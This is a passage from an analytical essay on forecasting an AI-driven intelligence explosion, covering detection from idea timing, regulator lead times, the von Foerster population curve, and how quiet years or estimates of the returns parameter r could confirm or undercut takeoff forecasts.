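Real observers would do worse than the table suggests. Li and colleagues assume that the observer knows the normal rate of ideas, knows how much each idea would speed up the next one, and sees every idea as it arrives. They also assume that the acceleration begins exactly when the record does. If the normal rate were unknown, they think the observer would need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though they haven't proved it. If the strength of the acceleration were unknown, no fixed number of ideas would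 be enough to catch every case, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady progress. Finally, they assume that the observer decides only once, at a set point. Repeating the test after every idea would produce more false alarms.

However, the observer in this exercise sees only the timing of ideas. A regulator who could also see experiments on r, generation times and the share of work done by AI would have evidence that the model leaves out. Li and colleagues say their dates are not forecasts. Nobody knows how large a typical idea in AI research is.

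In their model, even an observer who knew all the parameters would face uncertainty about the remaining time in proportion to its length. If each idea produces one doubling, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government response that takes twelve months and must be ready with 95% probability therefore has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the response would have to start earlier than that.

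### Whether the forecast can fail before its date

Some forecasts of sudden growth fail well before the date they predict, because they also imply a path leading up to it. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. As Li and colleagues recount, it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve implied that population growth would rise from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 6% in 2010. Actual growth left that path decades before 2026, peaking at a little over 2% in the 1960s and falling to about 1.2% by 2010.

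Yudkowsky forecasts ordinary growth until an abrupt end, so a quiet year doesn't distinguish his view from those of many opponents, who also expect one. Quiet years can still count against such a forecast. Suppose one person expects a takeoff at a random moment in the next 20 years, and another expects it only at the very end of that period. After ten quiet years, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of two. Christiano used this kind of example to explain why his revenue argument could only count against a fast takeoff. He accepted that no comparable evidence could support one before it happened, and thought this was how such forecasts work.

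The individual steps of the argument for a fast takeoff can gain or lose support before any predicted date arrives. If repeated experiments on fixed chips found an r of 1.5, that would be good evidence for a fast takeoff, while an r of 0.5 would be good evidence against one.

Conditional forecasts are the easiest to test. The 17-month example predicts what will happen once AI does all the research, so the 17 months start then. Even after that point, a period without an explosion would count against the forecast only gradually, because an r barely above 1 produces an explosion only after a very long wait. Li and colleagues worked through a range of values for r based on one of the published estimates, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the model has an even chance of reaching infinity within about 17 months, but a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance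 of taking more than ten. On those numbers, five years of full automation without an explosion would lower the chance that r is above 1 from 74% to about 30%, and ten years would lower it to about 18%.

Forecasters could make the test much sharper by saying in advance what would count as failure. Chan and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition of an intelligence explosion that an observer could apply, and leave it to future work. Christiano's criterion, a four-year doubling of world output, is precise but concerns the economy rather than research. For a software explosion, the criterion could be that, with chips held fixed, the pace of progress rises tenfold within three years of AI taking over all the research. If the pace had only doubled by then, the 17-month version would fail the test, even if someone still expected an explosion later.
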